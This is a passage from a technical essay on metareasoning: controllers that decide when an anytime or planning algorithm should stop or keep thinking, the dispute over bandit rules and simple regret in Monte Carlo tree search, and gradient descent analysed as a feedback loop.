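In the example, after a successful first step, stopping nets 0.6 and continuing nets 0.8, so the program continues. After a stall, stopping nets 0.4 and continuing nets 0.3, so it stops. Before the first step, continuing is worth the average of 0.8 and 0.4, which is 0.6, and stopping is worth 0.5, so the program takes the first step. The programmer can do this calculation beforehand and store the results in a table. While the algorithm runs, the controller only has to look up the decision for the current quality and time. Zilberstein, Charpillet and Chassaing also used dynamic programming to choose the lengths of contract runs when the deadline is random.

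The stalling example needs a small addition to the basic profile. An answer of quality 0.5 has a good chance of improving before the first step and no chance after a stall, so quality alone doesn't predict improvement. The state must also record whether the algorithm has stalled, or at least how long it has run. Hansen and Zilberstein allow for this by letting the profile depend on other features of the computation, though they think quality is usually enough.

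When checking progress takes a lot of computation, their policy chooses both how long to run the algorithm and whether to check progress at the end of that run or stop and use the answer. The controller can then check more often when progress is less certain.

The measurement can also be wrong. The metalevel MDP had no sensor error because its state was just the list of results, but progress toward the best answer is harder to observe. Hansen and Zilberstein give the example of a route planner for which the shortest possible tour may be 100 for one set of cities and 250 for another. A current tour of 260 is nearly optimal for the second set but far from optimal for the first. The useful measure of quality is the ratio of the current length to the shortest possible length, which the program can't know without solving the problem. A monitor has to estimate this ratio or use a proven bound on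 it, and its estimates may lead it to stop at the wrong time.

Svegliato, Wray and Zilberstein (2018), in *Meta-Level Control of Anytime Algorithms with Online Performance Prediction*, object to using performance profiles. Compiling a profile can require solving more than a thousand sample problems to completion, and it must be redone whenever the algorithm changes. The profile also describes an average problem, which may differ from the current one. Their controller instead fits a curve to the progress on the current problem, refits it about every tenth of a second, and uses it to predict future solution quality. The myopic version compares the current answer with the next predicted one, while the other version compares it with the best answer predicted for any later time.

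They tested both against Hansen and Zilberstein's controllers, which used compiled profiles, on route-planning problems with 50 to 90 cities. The figures below are the average utility lost compared with stopping at the best moment, across five problem sizes.

| Controller | Compiled profile | Prediction from current run |
|---|---|---|
| Myopic | 34% to 57% | 14% to 37% |
| Looks further ahead | 1.8% to 3.7% | 1.1% to 1.6% |

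Looking further ahead made much more difference than the source of the predictions. Svegliato and colleagues had set the value of quality and the penalty for time so that neither stopping at once nor running to the end was a good policy. Bad timing therefore does more harm in these problems than it would in many real ones. Still, the single-step assumption that worked well in Russell and Wefald's Othello program led to very poor results here, because the algorithm's progress includes flat stretches where a controller that looks only one step ahead stops too early.

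### When the world does not wait

So far, the program has subtracted a penalty for time from the quality of its answer. Dean and Boddy already saw that this might be too simple. If all that matters is finishing a job soon, a robot should stop deliberating when another second of thought would save less than a second of action. They also noted that thinking longer can make a decision worse, because the observations behind it go out of date.

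*When to Plan* (2026) measures thinking and acting in the same units of time. Planning k moves ahead takes αk units and carrying out the plan takes k more, while reacting without planning takes one unit per move. If α is 0.25, an eight-move plan takes 10 units, so it has to save more than two moves compared with reacting. The agent learns when a plan is likely to save that much. In the video game Tetris, the player can see the deadline approach as a piece falls. *Realtime-Bench* (2026) points out that the player can compare placements while the piece is high up but must leave enough time to make the moves.

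A single penalty for time is not enough when the world changes while the agent thinks. *Metareasoning for Planning Under Uncertainty* (Lin et al., 2015) gives the example of a Mars rover deciding what to do as a sandstorm approaches. The paper's model includes an action called NOP, for "no operation", which the agent takes in order to think. During a NOP the agent may stay where it is, or a tidal wave may carry it somewhere else. The right decision therefore depends on both the state of the world and the agent's "state of mind", meaning everything in the planning algorithm's memory. To keep the calculation manageable, Lin and colleagues assume at each step that the agent will never think again afterwards, which is a form of the myopic rule.

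Budd, Lacerda and Hawes (2026), in *Think Fast! Learning to Control Online Reasoning in Stochastic Environments*, keep the joint state and drop the myopic assumption. Each state of their metalevel MDP is a pair (s, χ), where s is the state of the world and χ is the complete internal state of the planner, including its search trees and value estimates. The controller chooses between two kinds of action:

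- **Plan:** the planner runs for a fixed period with settings that the controller picks. The world then changes as it would if the agent did nothing, and the planner updates itself for the new situation.
- **Act:** the agent carries out the one action that the planner currently recommends.

Planning and acting both add to the same total cost, and the goal is to reach the destination with that total as low as possible. Planning in a state costs as much as being idle there for the same length of time.

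This MDP is far too large to solve for each new problem, so Budd and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a neural network to control the planner. The network receives the state of the world, a short description of the problem and, instead of the planner's full memory, a few summary figures. One of these is the planner's estimate of the total remaining cost if the agent pauses now. The planner works by simulating trips to the goal and tightening upper and lower bounds on the cost from each state, and the controller can adjust a weight that trades solution quality for speed. The researchers trained the network on 10,000 randomly generated problems in each domain and tested it on 1,000 new ones.

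In the racetrack domain, a car accelerates across a grid toward either of two finish lines. An obstacle may block the nearer one, and the car finds out only when it gets there. The efficient approach is to make a simple plan for the nearer line and work out the longer route only if the way is blocked. In the radiation domain, a robot crosses a contaminated area and tries to keep its total exposure low. It absorbs radiation while thinking as well as while moving, so it should think in the less contaminated places.

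Budd and colleagues compared their controller with three others. The first gives planning a fixed share of the time, set to the best of a range of shares they tried. The second is the myopic controller from Lin and colleagues. The third, from Budd and colleagues' earlier paper *Stop! Planner Time*, learns how long to plan but does all its planning before the agent sets off. They divided each controller's cost by the cost of the optimal policy, so a ratio of 1 would mean optimal behaviour with no added cost from thinking, and the excess is the amount above 1. The table gives the mean excess of each of the other controllers as a multiple of the new controller's.

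| Rival controller | Racetrack | Radiation |
|---|---|---|
| Best fixed share | 1.51 | not significantly worse than planning first |
| Myopic | 1.37 | 2.4 |
| Learned, plans only at the start | 1.30 | 2.9 |

The learned controller's advantage over both adaptive rivals was statistically significant in both domains. In the racetrack, it planned more when the obstacle was present, and did that planning after reaching it. In one radiation problem, it planned for four periods at the start, moved to a spot with less radiation to plan for longer, and then paused only once more on an 80-step trip. The myopic controller accounts for the radiation at the robot's current position, but can't delay planning until the robot reaches a safer place. Removing the learned controller's ability to adjust the planner's settings made almost no difference in this domain, so its gain came mostly from foresight about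 when to think. In the racetrack, the same change made performance 18% worse.

To isolate the effect of the world changing while the agent thinks, Budd and colleagues also replaced the estimated total remaining cost after a pause with the immediate cost of pausing. This had no significant effect in the radiation domain, where the robot stays put while it thinks. It raised the mean excess cost by 10% in the racetrack domain, where a car already in motion may keep moving, so a controller there needs to predict where the car will be when it finishes thinking.

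Budd and colleagues designed both domains to reward good timing, and they tested the controller on the same kinds of problem it had trained on. The planner also had a perfect model of its surroundings. *Learning Robot Metareasoning* (2026) reports more mixed results on three robot tasks. Its controller learned to vary its planning time in navigation and in flying a load on a cable, where some stretches are much harder than others. In an object-pushing task, it settled on a constant planning time, which did as well as the best fixed budget. When difficulty hardly varies, a closed-loop controller has little to respond to, and a schedule is good enough.

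### Making time to think

Budd and colleagues point out a drawback in how their system divides decisions between the controller and the planner. The controller decides when to plan, but the planner alone decides where the robot goes, and it does not account for the penalty of future planning. Suppose there is a clean spot slightly off the robot's route where planning would incur almost no penalty. The planner won't send the robot there, because the detour does nothing to solve the navigation problem, and the controller has no way to do so. The robot can plan at such a spot only if its route happens to pass through it.

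Cserna, Ruml and Frank (2017), in *Planning Time to Think*, had already built a planner that avoids a similar problem. They start with the example of a driver who slows down before a motorway exit to have more time with the map. Suppose one exit leads to a 30-minute journey, and another to a journey of either 15 or 45 minutes, with equal chances. A driver without time to check the map expects a 30-minute journey either way. Slowing down adds 3 minutes but lets the driver check and take the second exit only if its journey is 15 minutes. The expected journey time is then the average of 15 and 30 minutes, plus the 3-minute delay, which comes to 25.5 minutes.

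Cserna and colleagues' program, Slo'RTS, makes this calculation for every action it considers. It predicts how far its estimates might change during the action, then rates the action by the expected time to the goal from the best follow-up available when the action ends. In simple grid worlds with irreversible turns, it slowed down before the important ones and reached the goal sooner than a standard planner that always took the faster of two equivalent moves.

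In these settings, the description of search as control is literal. In the racetrack, the plant includes a moving car as well as the program's own information. Deciding to compute has physical consequences, which the controller learns about by observing the world. Two of Demski's marks of selection are also absent. The quality of a candidate depends on earlier choices, since an exit is worthless once the driver has passed it while comparing exits. The final output is also not all that matters, because radiation absorbed while thinking counts as much as radiation absorbed on the way.

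This supports the reduction claim more strongly than the metalevel MDP did on its own, but only for search in a world that keeps changing. Much search takes place while nothing relevant changes, and *Learning to Reason in Real-Time* (2026) notes that language models are also usually trained to reason in an environment that stays still until they act. Even in a changing world, the controlled system still compares actions. Budd and colleagues' controller treats its planner as a black box, but that planner compares possible actions before recommending one. Slo'RTS removes the boundary between planner and controller, so choosing to drive slowly is also a decision to compute. It still makes that choice by estimating the cost of each available action and taking the lowest.

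## Monte Carlo tree search and the dispute over bandits

Monte Carlo tree search is a planning method that controls its own computation. It judges moves by simulating games, and it uses the results so far to decide where the next simulation should go. Most versions decide with a rule that mathematicians developed for choosing among slot machines. Critics object that this rule may be designed for the wrong problem, because it treats simulated moves like a gambler's bets, and a program loses nothing when a simulated move turns out badly.

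### One iteration

The program keeps a tree of positions, which at first contains only the current one. For each move in the tree it stores N, the number of simulations that have included the move, and Q, their average result, where a win counts as 1 and a loss as 0. Each iteration has four steps:

1. Select: starting from the current position, the program uses a selection rule to choose a move, then a reply, and so on until it reaches a position outside the tree.
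2. Expand: it adds that position to the tree.
3. Simulate: it plays random moves from there to the end of the game.
4. Back up: for every move it chose inside the tree, it adds 1 to N and updates the average, Q ← Q + (r − Q)/N, where r is the result.

The program can stop after any iteration and play the move with the highest Q, so this is an anytime algorithm. *To UCT, or not to UCT?* (Domshlak and Feldman, 2013) points out that versions of the method differ mostly in the selection rule. This rule does the same job as the line that Poole and Mackworth's generic search leaves unspecified.

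A program could give every move the same number of simulations. Kocsis and Szepesvári pointed out in *Bandit based Monte-Carlo Planning* (2006) that if a program could instead ignore half of the moves at every level of the tree, a search 20 levels deep would take about a millionth of the work. But the program has to simulate a move at least a few times to find out that it is bad, and a good move can lose its first few simulations by chance.

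### A slot machine at every position

Gamblers have the same difficulty in the *multi-armed bandit* problem. A gambler faces several slot machines with unknown average payoffs and chooses one to play on each turn. The usual measure of success is *cumulative regret*, the total loss from not always playing the best machine:

R_n = Σ_t (μ* − μ_t),

where μ* is the average payoff of the best machine and μ_t that of the machine played on turn t. For a large class of payoffs, no strategy can keep this total from growing at least as fast as the logarithm of n.

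A simple rule called UCB1 achieves logarithmic growth. After playing every machine once, the gambler always plays the one with the highest value of

Q_i + √(2 ln n / n_i),

where Q_i is the machine's average payoff so far, n_i the number of times the gambler has played it, and n the number of plays on all machines. The second term is a bonus for uncertainty. It shrinks as the gambler plays that machine and slowly grows while the gambler plays others. Its size comes from a standard bound on averages: after n plays in total, the chance that a machine's true average is above its score is at most 1/n⁴. The gambler is therefore playing the machine that could plausibly be the best.

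Suppose a program has run 100 simulations on two moves. Move A has won 60% of its 60 simulations, and move B has won 50% of its 40. A's bonus is 0.392 and B's is 0.480, so A scores 0.992 and B scores 0.980, and the program simulates A. If A loses that simulation, its score drops to 0.979 while B's stays at about 0.980, so the program simulates B next. If A wins, its score rises to 0.996 and the program simulates A again. This is closed-loop control, because the program uses the result of one simulation to choose the next.

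If the two averages stay at 0.60 and 0.50, B gets about 880 of the first 10,000 simulations and about 2,500 of the first million. Its share falls toward zero, but the program never entirely stops simulating it.

Kocsis and Szepesvári's algorithm, UCT (for "UCB applied to trees"), treats every position as a separate bandit problem, with the available moves as the machines. At the opponent's turns, the program applies the rule from the opponent's point of view. The theory of UCB1 assumes that each machine's average payoff is fixed, but a move's average result changes as the program learns to choose better moves further down the tree. Kocsis and Szepesvári prove that, with a suitably larger bonus, the probability of choosing the wrong move at the top of the tree still falls to zero.

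They tested UCT on random game trees in which each move adds a hidden number to a running total and the sign of the final total decides the winner. Some trees had two moves per position and 20 levels, and others had eight moves and eight levels. UCT found the correct move after about as many simulations as the number of final positions alpha-beta had to examine, and was faster if a small error rate was acceptable. Sampling every move equally often levelled off at a substantial error rate, because it judged each move by how well it did against random replies.

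### Adding a policy network

UCB1 requires the program to try every option once, which is a heavy demand in Go, where a full-sized board offers up to 362 actions. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero and its successor AlphaZero, which also plays chess and shogi, reduce this work with a neural network that looks at a position and gives each move a a probability of being the best. Danihelka, Guez and colleagues (2022), in *Policy Improvement by Planning with Gumbel*, give AlphaZero's rule as choosing the move with the highest value of

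Q(a) + c · π(a) · √(1 + Σ_b N(b)) / (1 + N(a)),

where π(a) is the network's probability for move a, N(a) is the number of simulations of that move, the sum runs over all moves in the position, and c sets the overall size of the bonus. An untried move has a Q of zero. A value network also replaces the random playout by estimating who will win from the new position.

Suppose the position above has a third, untried move, C, and the network gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05. With c = 1, AlphaZero's rule gives A a score of 0.715, B 0.561 and C 0.502, so the program simulates A. UCB1 would require it to try C first. Under AlphaZero's rule, if A's average stays the same, the program will not try C until it has run about 80 more simulations, and it may never try a move with a probability of 0.001.

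### What a bad trial costs

Bubeck, Munos and Stoltz (2008), in *Pure Exploration in Finitely–Armed and Continuous–Armed Bandits*, objected that cumulative regret is the wrong measure for choosing a move. They compare two kinds of product test. In a trial of treatments for a severe disease, every patient who gets the worse treatment is harmed, so each trial matters. A company testing formulas for a face cream needs only to find the best one to sell, and it doesn't matter how many bad formulas it tests on the way. Go programs are like the cream company. Simulating a bad move takes as much computer time as simulating a good one, and nobody has to play it. Bubeck and colleagues say that this observation led them to define *simple regret*,

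r_n = μ* − μ_J,

where J is the option finally chosen after n trials.

The two measures can favour different allocations. Suppose that moves A and B really win 60% and 50% of the time, and that the program has 1,000 simulations. A split of 750 to 250, which is close to what UCB1 would produce, gives up 25 expected wins compared with simulating only A, while an even split gives up 50. A gambler whose winnings depend on every trial should therefore prefer the uneven split. But a program that will play only one of the moves should prefer the even split, because it leaves about a 0.07% chance that B will have the higher average at the end, compared with about 0.3% for the uneven split.

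Bubeck and colleagues prove that this conflict is general. If a strategy guarantees that cumulative regret grows no faster than some function ε(n), then for any set of three or more options that pay 0 or 1 (with different averages, none equal to 1), there is an ordering for which

E[r_n] ≥ (Δ/2) · e^(−D·ε(n)),

where Δ is the gap between the best two options and D is a constant. UCB1 keeps ε(n) down to ln n, so its simple regret can't shrink faster than a power of n. If the program divides its trials evenly and picks the option with the best average, simple regret shrinks exponentially.

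The proof considers the case where the best option happens to lose its early trials. A strategy with low cumulative regret gives very few trials to options that look poor, so the best option then gets few further trials. The probability of an unbroken run of losses falls exponentially with the length of the run. When that length grows only like ln n, where n is the total number of trials, the probability falls only polynomially in n.

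This result applies to large numbers of trials. For small or moderate numbers, Bubeck and colleagues show in theory and in simulations that UCB can have lower simple regret than an even division of trials. An even division gives hopeless options as many trials as promising ones, which is wasteful when there are many options and few trials.

A better method would drop the hopeless options and divide its trials among the rest. Successive Rejects, which Audibert, Bubeck and Munos proposed in 2010, divides the budget into phases. In each phase it tries all the remaining options equally often and then drops the one with the lowest average. Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi's survey, *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems* (2012), gives its simple regret as about exp(−c·n/(H ln K)), where K is the number of options, c is a constant, and H is the sum of 1/Δ_i² over all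 the options except the best, with Δ_i the gap between option i and the best. H is large when some options are close to the best, and telling those options from the best takes many trials.

### The selection problem

Hay and colleagues agree that UCT applies bandit algorithms to problems that are not bandit problems. They say that, as a result, UCT too rarely simulates moves that currently look bad and has no rule for when to stop simulating. They argue that the right model is the *selection problem* from statistics, which goes back to work by Bechhofer in 1954. In this problem, someone must choose one of several options, such as batches of a product, and can pay to test samples first. The metalevel MDP is a formal version of this problem.

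For Go, they needed a rule that works without prior probabilities for each move's value. They derived upper limits on the value of further simulations. If A is the current leader, the limit per simulation for another move i is

(2(1 − Q_A)/n_i) · exp(−1.37 (Q_A − Q_i)² n_i).

The factor 1 − Q_A is the most by which move i could turn out to be better than A, and the exponential bounds the probability that more simulations will put move i ahead. The formula for A is similar, with Q_B, the average of the second-best move, in place of 1 − Q_A and A's own count in place of n_i. The program simulates the move with the highest bound and stops when every bound is below a threshold.

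In the worked example, where A has won 60% of 60 simulations and B 50% of 40, the limit is 0.0073 for A and 0.0116 for B. The program therefore simulates B, while UCB1 would simulate A. The rules differ even more later in the search. After 10,000 simulations, divided as UCB1 would divide them, the larger limit is about 0.000000005. The Go experiment used a threshold of one in a million, so the program would have stopped long before then, whereas UCB1 has no stopping rule.

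The two problems also differ in structure. In the 1970s, John Gittins proved that a bandit problem has an optimal index strategy if the machines are independent and payoffs lose value at a constant rate over time. The gambler calculates a number for each machine from that machine's history alone, then plays the machine with the highest number. The selection problem has no such optimal strategy. In the earlier example with three candidates, raising the known value of the third changed which of the other two to check first. An index for each uncertain candidate would have stayed the same, so it could not have produced the switch.

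The known value matters because it determines what the program can fall back on. The second candidate is worth either 0.25 or 1.75. If the known candidate is worth 0, finding out that the second is worth 0.25 doesn't make the known one a better choice. If the known candidate is worth 1, it does, so checking the second candidate becomes more useful. (Weitzman's rule for a related problem is an index and is optimal, but it forbids choosing an option without checking it first.)

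The blinkered policy plans simulations of one candidate at a time, treating the best of the other candidates as if its value were known exactly. It then runs the first simulation of the plan with the highest value. This splits a problem with 25 candidates into 25 problems with one uncertain candidate each, and the time needed grows only in proportion to the number of candidates.

In the tests with 25 candidates described earlier, Hay and colleagues also gave UCB1 good stopping rules, but it still did worse than the blinkered policy. Its lack of a stopping rule was therefore not its only weakness. They then gave every method the same fixed number of simulations, from 200 to 2,000, so that stopping was no longer a factor. Averaged over 10,000 trials, UCB1 was always considerably worse than the rules based on the value of information. These conditions were ideal for their theory, because each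 simulation was an independent sample of one candidate and there was no tree.

To test their approach, they modified Pachi, a strong Go program, and played it against the UCT version on a small 9×9 board. The modified program used the value-of-information rule to choose among moves in the current position and UCT everywhere deeper in the tree. It could also stop early and save unused simulations for later moves. With 10,000 simulations a move, it won 64% of 1,000 games, equivalent to a lead of about 100 points on the Elo scale used to rate chess players.

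A lead this large over 1,000 games is too big to be luck, but the experiment tried several stopping thresholds to find a good one. The lead also reflects both choosing better simulations and saving time for later moves. Stopping early helped most at intermediate budgets, as Hay and colleagues expected. It leads to bad moves when there are few simulations, and when there are a great many, a few more for a later move help little.

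### Inside the tree

Hay and colleagues kept UCT below the top of the tree because simulations there have a different purpose. The program chooses a move only at the top, and it uses the deeper simulations to estimate how much positions are worth so that it can choose well. The researchers had no better method than UCT for making these estimates.

A bandit rule is useful here because of the way the program calculates a position's value. Suppose that A and B are moves available to the program at some deeper position. The position is really worth 0.60, since the program would play A if it got there. But the value passed up the tree is the average of all the simulations that went through the position. If half of them used B, this average is 0.55 however many there are. With UCB1, it is about 0.56 after 100 simulations and 0.591 after 10,000. In general, when the moves have fixed values,

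expected average = μ* − E[R_n]/n.

The error in the estimate equals the cumulative regret divided by the number of simulations. Simulating a bad move does some harm at these positions because its result goes into the average.

The program could avoid this by passing the highest average up the tree instead of the average of all simulations. Kocsis and Szepesvári tried this with even sampling and found that it made more errors than plain averaging at the budgets they tested, although it would eventually find the right move. With few simulations, the highest average often belongs to a move that was merely lucky.

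Domshlak and Feldman argue that a program can get good estimates without a bandit rule. In their algorithm BRUE, each simulation begins with random moves down to a certain depth and then follows the moves that currently look best. The program uses the result to update only its estimate for the move at the point where it switched. The random moves explore the tree without affecting any averages, and the estimates come from following the moves that look best. BRUE's simple regret shrinks exponentially with the number of simulations, while UCT's shrinks polynomially at best.

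BRUE takes longer to get started than UCT, which sometimes found a reasonable move sooner in tests on a sailing problem. A modified version of BRUE did better than UCT from the beginning. It also came first in all five domains that Domshlak and Feldman tried from a 2011 planning competition, with five seconds of planning time. UCT scored about the same there as a method with no bandit rule. However, these tests excluded the problem-specific knowledge that strong programs rely on.

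The other reply to the critics is that bandit rules have worked. MoGo, one of the strongest Go programs of its time, had UCT at its core, and AlphaZero used a rule from the same family to reach superhuman strength. AlphaZero must choose the positions it examines well, because it defeated Stockfish, a conventional chess program, while examining far fewer. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) gives their speeds in chess as 80,000 positions a second for AlphaZero and 70 million for Stockfish.

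It is less clear how much the bandit rule contributed to these successes. Domshlak and Feldman found that successful UCT programs all used other ways of estimating the value of moves as well. MoGo also used a shortcut that pools the results of a move wherever it occurs later in a simulation. With this shortcut, MoGo played best when its developers set the exploration bonus to zero, so that it always simulated the move that looked best. AlphaZero gets much of its guidance from its neural networks. These successes are good evidence that concentrating simulations on promising moves works, but much weaker evidence for any particular formula.

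### Sequential halving and Gumbel AlphaZero

In 2013, Karnin, Koren and Somekh proposed *sequential halving*, a faster relative of Successive Rejects. The program divides its simulations equally among several rounds. In each round, it simulates all remaining moves equally often and then drops the worse half. With 8 moves and 24 simulations, it runs three rounds of 8 simulations. Each move gets one simulation in the first round, the four survivors get two each in the second, and the last two get four each in the third.

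Sequential halving fixes the number of simulations in each round in advance and uses the results only to choose which moves receive them, so it is partly open-loop. It is also a contract algorithm, because the program must know its total budget before it starts, whereas UCT can stop at any time.

Danihelka and colleagues put this method at the top of AlphaZero's tree. They accept the critics' argument that only the final choice of move matters at the current position, because no other estimate in the tree depends on its average. Their new program, Gumbel AlphaZero, also fixes another problem, which is that search can make play worse when there are too few simulations to try every move. Suppose three moves are worth 0, 0 and 1, and the network gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Picking a move at random with these probabilities earns 0.2 on average. A program that uses two simulations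 to try the two most probable moves, then plays the better one, always earns 0.

To avoid this, the program adds a random number from the Gumbel distribution, g(a), to the logarithm of each move's probability. The move with the highest total is then a random draw from the network's probabilities, and taking the top m totals gives m different moves to examine. Sequential halving narrows these down to the move with the highest value of

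g(a) + log π(a) + σ(Q(a)),

where σ is a function that increases with Q. Adding σ(Q) can replace the original random draw only with a move that has a higher Q. If the estimates are correct, the program therefore plays at least as well on average as it would by following the network alone.

Danihelka and colleagues trained several versions of MuZero, a successor to AlphaZero that learns the rules. On a 9×9 Go board, the original MuZero failed to learn with 16 or fewer simulations a move, while the Gumbel version learned reliably with two. On the full-sized board, with 400 simulations a move, the Gumbel version did at least as well as the original.

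These results give little support to the argument about simple regret. With 16 or fewer simulations, the Go program sampled as many moves as it had simulations, so sequential halving played almost no part. In the Atari games, Danihelka and colleagues did not use halving when there were 18 or fewer simulations, and the program still learned with only two simulations. They credit the improvement at small budgets to the Gumbel method of choosing moves. AlphaZero's rule already worked well when simulations were plentiful, which is when the choice between a bandit rule and halving could have made a real difference.

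The standard Gumbel version kept AlphaZero's bandit-style rule below the root. Hay and colleagues had used the same compromise in Go ten years earlier.

### Theory and systems since 2025

Clearer evidence for halving comes from language models. In *Revisiting Tree Search for LLMs*, Ugadiarov, Kuratov and colleagues (2026) used tree search to choose each sentence of the solutions written by Llama2-7B, a small model from 2023. A value network scored the partial solutions. The problems came from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics questions, and Game24, which asks the model to make 24 from four numbers. The table gives the percentage of correct answers with AlphaZero's search and with ReSCALE, which uses Gumbel sampling and sequential halving.

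| Search budget | GSM8K, AlphaZero | GSM8K, ReSCALE | Game24, AlphaZero | Game24, ReSCALE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 56.0 | 55.1 | 74.4 | 71.6 |
| Medium | 56.7 | 57.9 | 84.3 | 83.4 |
| Large | 53.6 | 58.4 | 82.9 | 85.3 |

AlphaZero's search did slightly better with a small budget and clearly worse with a large one. Ugadiarov and colleagues examined its mistakes and found that it had put too many simulations into a few sentences and neglected alternatives that might have been better. The imbalance grew with the budget. Removing sequential halving from ReSCALE lowered its accuracy on GSM8K by 4.7%, while removing the Gumbel noise lowered it by 1.7%.

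This fits Bubeck and colleagues' finding that bandit rules can do well with few trials and fall behind with many. But their theorem predicts only that errors will disappear more slowly, so it doesn't explain why accuracy fell. Perhaps the value network overrated some partial solutions, and a larger budget let the search concentrate on them more.

Theorists have also begun to treat sampling inside the tree as part of choosing a move at the root. *ε-Good Action Identification in Fixed-Budget Monte Carlo Tree Search* (Li, Nguyen and Jun, 2026) studies games with one move and one reply. A program takes a fixed number of noisy samples of the final outcomes and then recommends a move. It is judged only on whether that move's worst outcome is close to the best that any move guarantees.

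Methods like Successive Rejects can fail here. In the chess example at the start, the replies to move A led to scores of +3 and −2, and move B was worth 0. Suppose a program samples the −2 reply until it is sure of the score, then drops that reply to save samples. The worst remaining reply to A scores +3, so A wrongly looks better than B. To prevent this, Li and colleagues add a rule for dropping a move together with all its replies.

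They prove that the probability of a bad recommendation falls roughly exponentially with the number of samples, and believe this is the first such guarantee for tree search with a fixed budget. The guarantee covers only two levels of the tree, and they have not shown that a better method is impossible. They also find that comparing replies to identify the worst one for every move is wasteful, because many of the comparisons don't affect which move is best. Russell had found the same thing for exact search when he derived the rules for skipping irrelevant nodes. Estimates inside the tree are useful only to the extent that they might change the decision at the top.

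Engineers have adopted the idea of simple regret more readily than any single algorithm. *Planning in Branch-and-Bound* (2025) cites the simple regret of the final choice as its reason for using Gumbel search in a program that solves optimization problems by splitting them into smaller ones. *PolarZero* (2025) uses Gumbel search to design error-correcting codes with fewer simulations. But *Particle Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2026), which runs many simulations in parallel, reports no benefit from sequential halving. In the later rounds, all the parallel simulations have to examine the same few moves, which may make them less varied.

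### What the simulations are for

Neither kind of regret suits a search in which only the best result matters. *Improving Monte Carlo Tree Search for Symbolic Regression* (2025) concerns programs that look for a formula to fit a set of data. Such a program can keep the best formula it finds, so a branch that usually gives terrible formulas but occasionally an excellent one is worth exploring. The paper therefore analyses a bandit problem in which the best option is the one with the highest attainable reward, rather than the highest average reward.

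Everyone in this dispute accepts that a program should use earlier results to choose each new simulation, and in that respect they all treat search as control. They disagree about which results count. Cumulative regret counts every trial, as every turn of Demski's guided missile counts, while simple regret counts only the final choice, which is one of Demski's marks of selection. The best next step can therefore depend on whether the program is trying to choose a move, estimate the value of a position or find one exceptional answer, even when the stored results and available simulations are the same, as they were for moves A and B.

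## Iterative optimizers analysed as feedback loops

Monte Carlo tree search stores results for many moves and chooses among them, whereas many numerical optimizers store only one candidate point and repeatedly improve it. The reduction claim applies most literally to these optimizers, because the same equations describe the optimizer and a feedback controller.

### Gradient descent as a loop

Gradient descent looks for the lowest point of a function f by repeatedly stepping downhill:

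x ← x − α f′(x),

where f′(x) is the slope at the current point, called the gradient when there are several variables, and α is the step size. In a control engineer's terms, the current point is the state, the gradient is the measurement, and the step size is the gain, which sets how strongly the controller reacts to a measurement.

Unlike a chess program, gradient descent can calculate an error the way a thermostat does. The location of the lowest point is unknown, but the slope there must be zero, so the measured slope can serve as the error, with zero as its target. Gradient descent also adds up its corrections, which engineers call integral control. Boyd's heater responded only to the current error and settled 0.45 degrees from its target. A controller that accumulates corrections keeps adjusting while any error remains, so gradient descent can settle only where the slope is zero.

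Take f(x) = 2x², which has its lowest point at 0 and a slope of 4x. Each step gives

x ← x − 4αx = (1 − 4α)x,

so it multiplies the error by 1 − 4α.

| Step size | Factor per step | Error after five steps, starting from 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.078 |
| 0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.4 | −0.6 | −0.078 |
| 0.5 | −1 | −1 |
| 0.6 | −1.4 | −5.4 |

The error shrinks if the factor is between −1 and 1, so the step size must be between 0 and 0.5. Above 0.5, every step overshoots the minimum by more than the last one did. A step size of 0.25 reaches the minimum in one step, but choosing it requires knowing that the curvature (the rate at which the slope changes) is exactly 4.

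With several variables, the steepest direction sets the limit. The function 2x² + 50y² has curvature 4 in one direction and 100 in the other, so the step size must stay below 0.02, and progress in the shallow direction is slow. In general, if the curvature lies between m and L, the limit is 2/L, and the error shrinks at each step by at least the factor

max(|1 − αm|, |1 − αL|).

This factor is smallest when α = 2/(L + m), when it equals (κ − 1)/(κ + 1), with κ = L/m. In the example, κ is 25 and the factor is 0.923, so reducing the error a thousandfold takes about 86 steps.

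### The gradient as an uncertain component

These calculations assume that the curvature in each direction is constant, which is rarely true. Control engineers often have to guarantee that a loop is stable when they know one of its components only within limits, and *Analysis and Design of Optimization Algorithms via Integral Quadratic Constraints* (Lessard, Recht and Packard, 2014) applies their methods to optimizers. The paper divides an algorithm into two parts connected in a loop. The first part computes the next point from past points and the latest gradient, using a known linear rule. The second part, which the paper treats as the uncertain component, returns the gradient at a given point.

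They then replace the gradient with an inequality that it must satisfy. With one variable, if the curvature is always between m and L, the gradient u at a distance y from the minimum must lie between my and Ly, so

(u − my)(Ly − u) ≥ 0.

A proof that uses only the inequality holds for every function of this kind. For gradient descent with one variable, we can write u = sy, where s is between m and L. The next error is then (1 − αs)y, and |1 − αs| is largest when s is at one end of its range, so the guaranteed factor is the same as for constant curvature. Lessard and colleagues prove this for any number of variables, and even for a function that changes from step to step, provided that the minimum stays in the same place.

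For more complicated algorithms, a computer searches for a measure of the error that must stay below a steadily shrinking bound. This search typically takes less than 10 milliseconds on a laptop.

The most striking result concerns the heavy-ball method, which adds momentum to gradient descent:

x ← x − α f′(x) + β(x − x_prev),

where x_prev is the point before the current one. With constant curvature and the best settings, momentum improves the factor from (κ − 1)/(κ + 1) to (√κ − 1)/(√κ + 1). When κ is 25, this reduces the 86 steps to about 17. But when the curvature could vary, Lessard and colleagues could guarantee convergence only for κ up to about 18.

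A missing guarantee doesn't prove that a method fails, because the test can reject loops that are stable. But it did suggest where to look for a failure, and one was found at κ = 25. The function in this example has slope 25x when x is below 1, x + 24 between 1 and 2, and 25x − 24 above 2. Its only minimum is at 0, but the heavy-ball method, started at 3.3, ends up cycling through roughly 2.12, 0.65 and −1.80. Plain gradient descent reaches the minimum with any step size below 0.08.

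A stability test from control engineering led to the discovery of this failure, which optimization researchers had not known about. This discovery is better evidence for the control view than a matching vocabulary would be.

The same analysis shows a trade-off between speed and robustness. If each measured gradient may be 1% too large, the loop can behave as if its steepest curvature were 1.01L, which lowers the step-size limit to 2/(1.01L). The fastest step, 2/(L + m), exceeds this limit if κ is above 100. A step of 1/L is safe but slower. Lessard and colleagues used their test to design algorithms between these extremes, as an engineer might tune a controller.

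### Connecting the algorithm to a power grid

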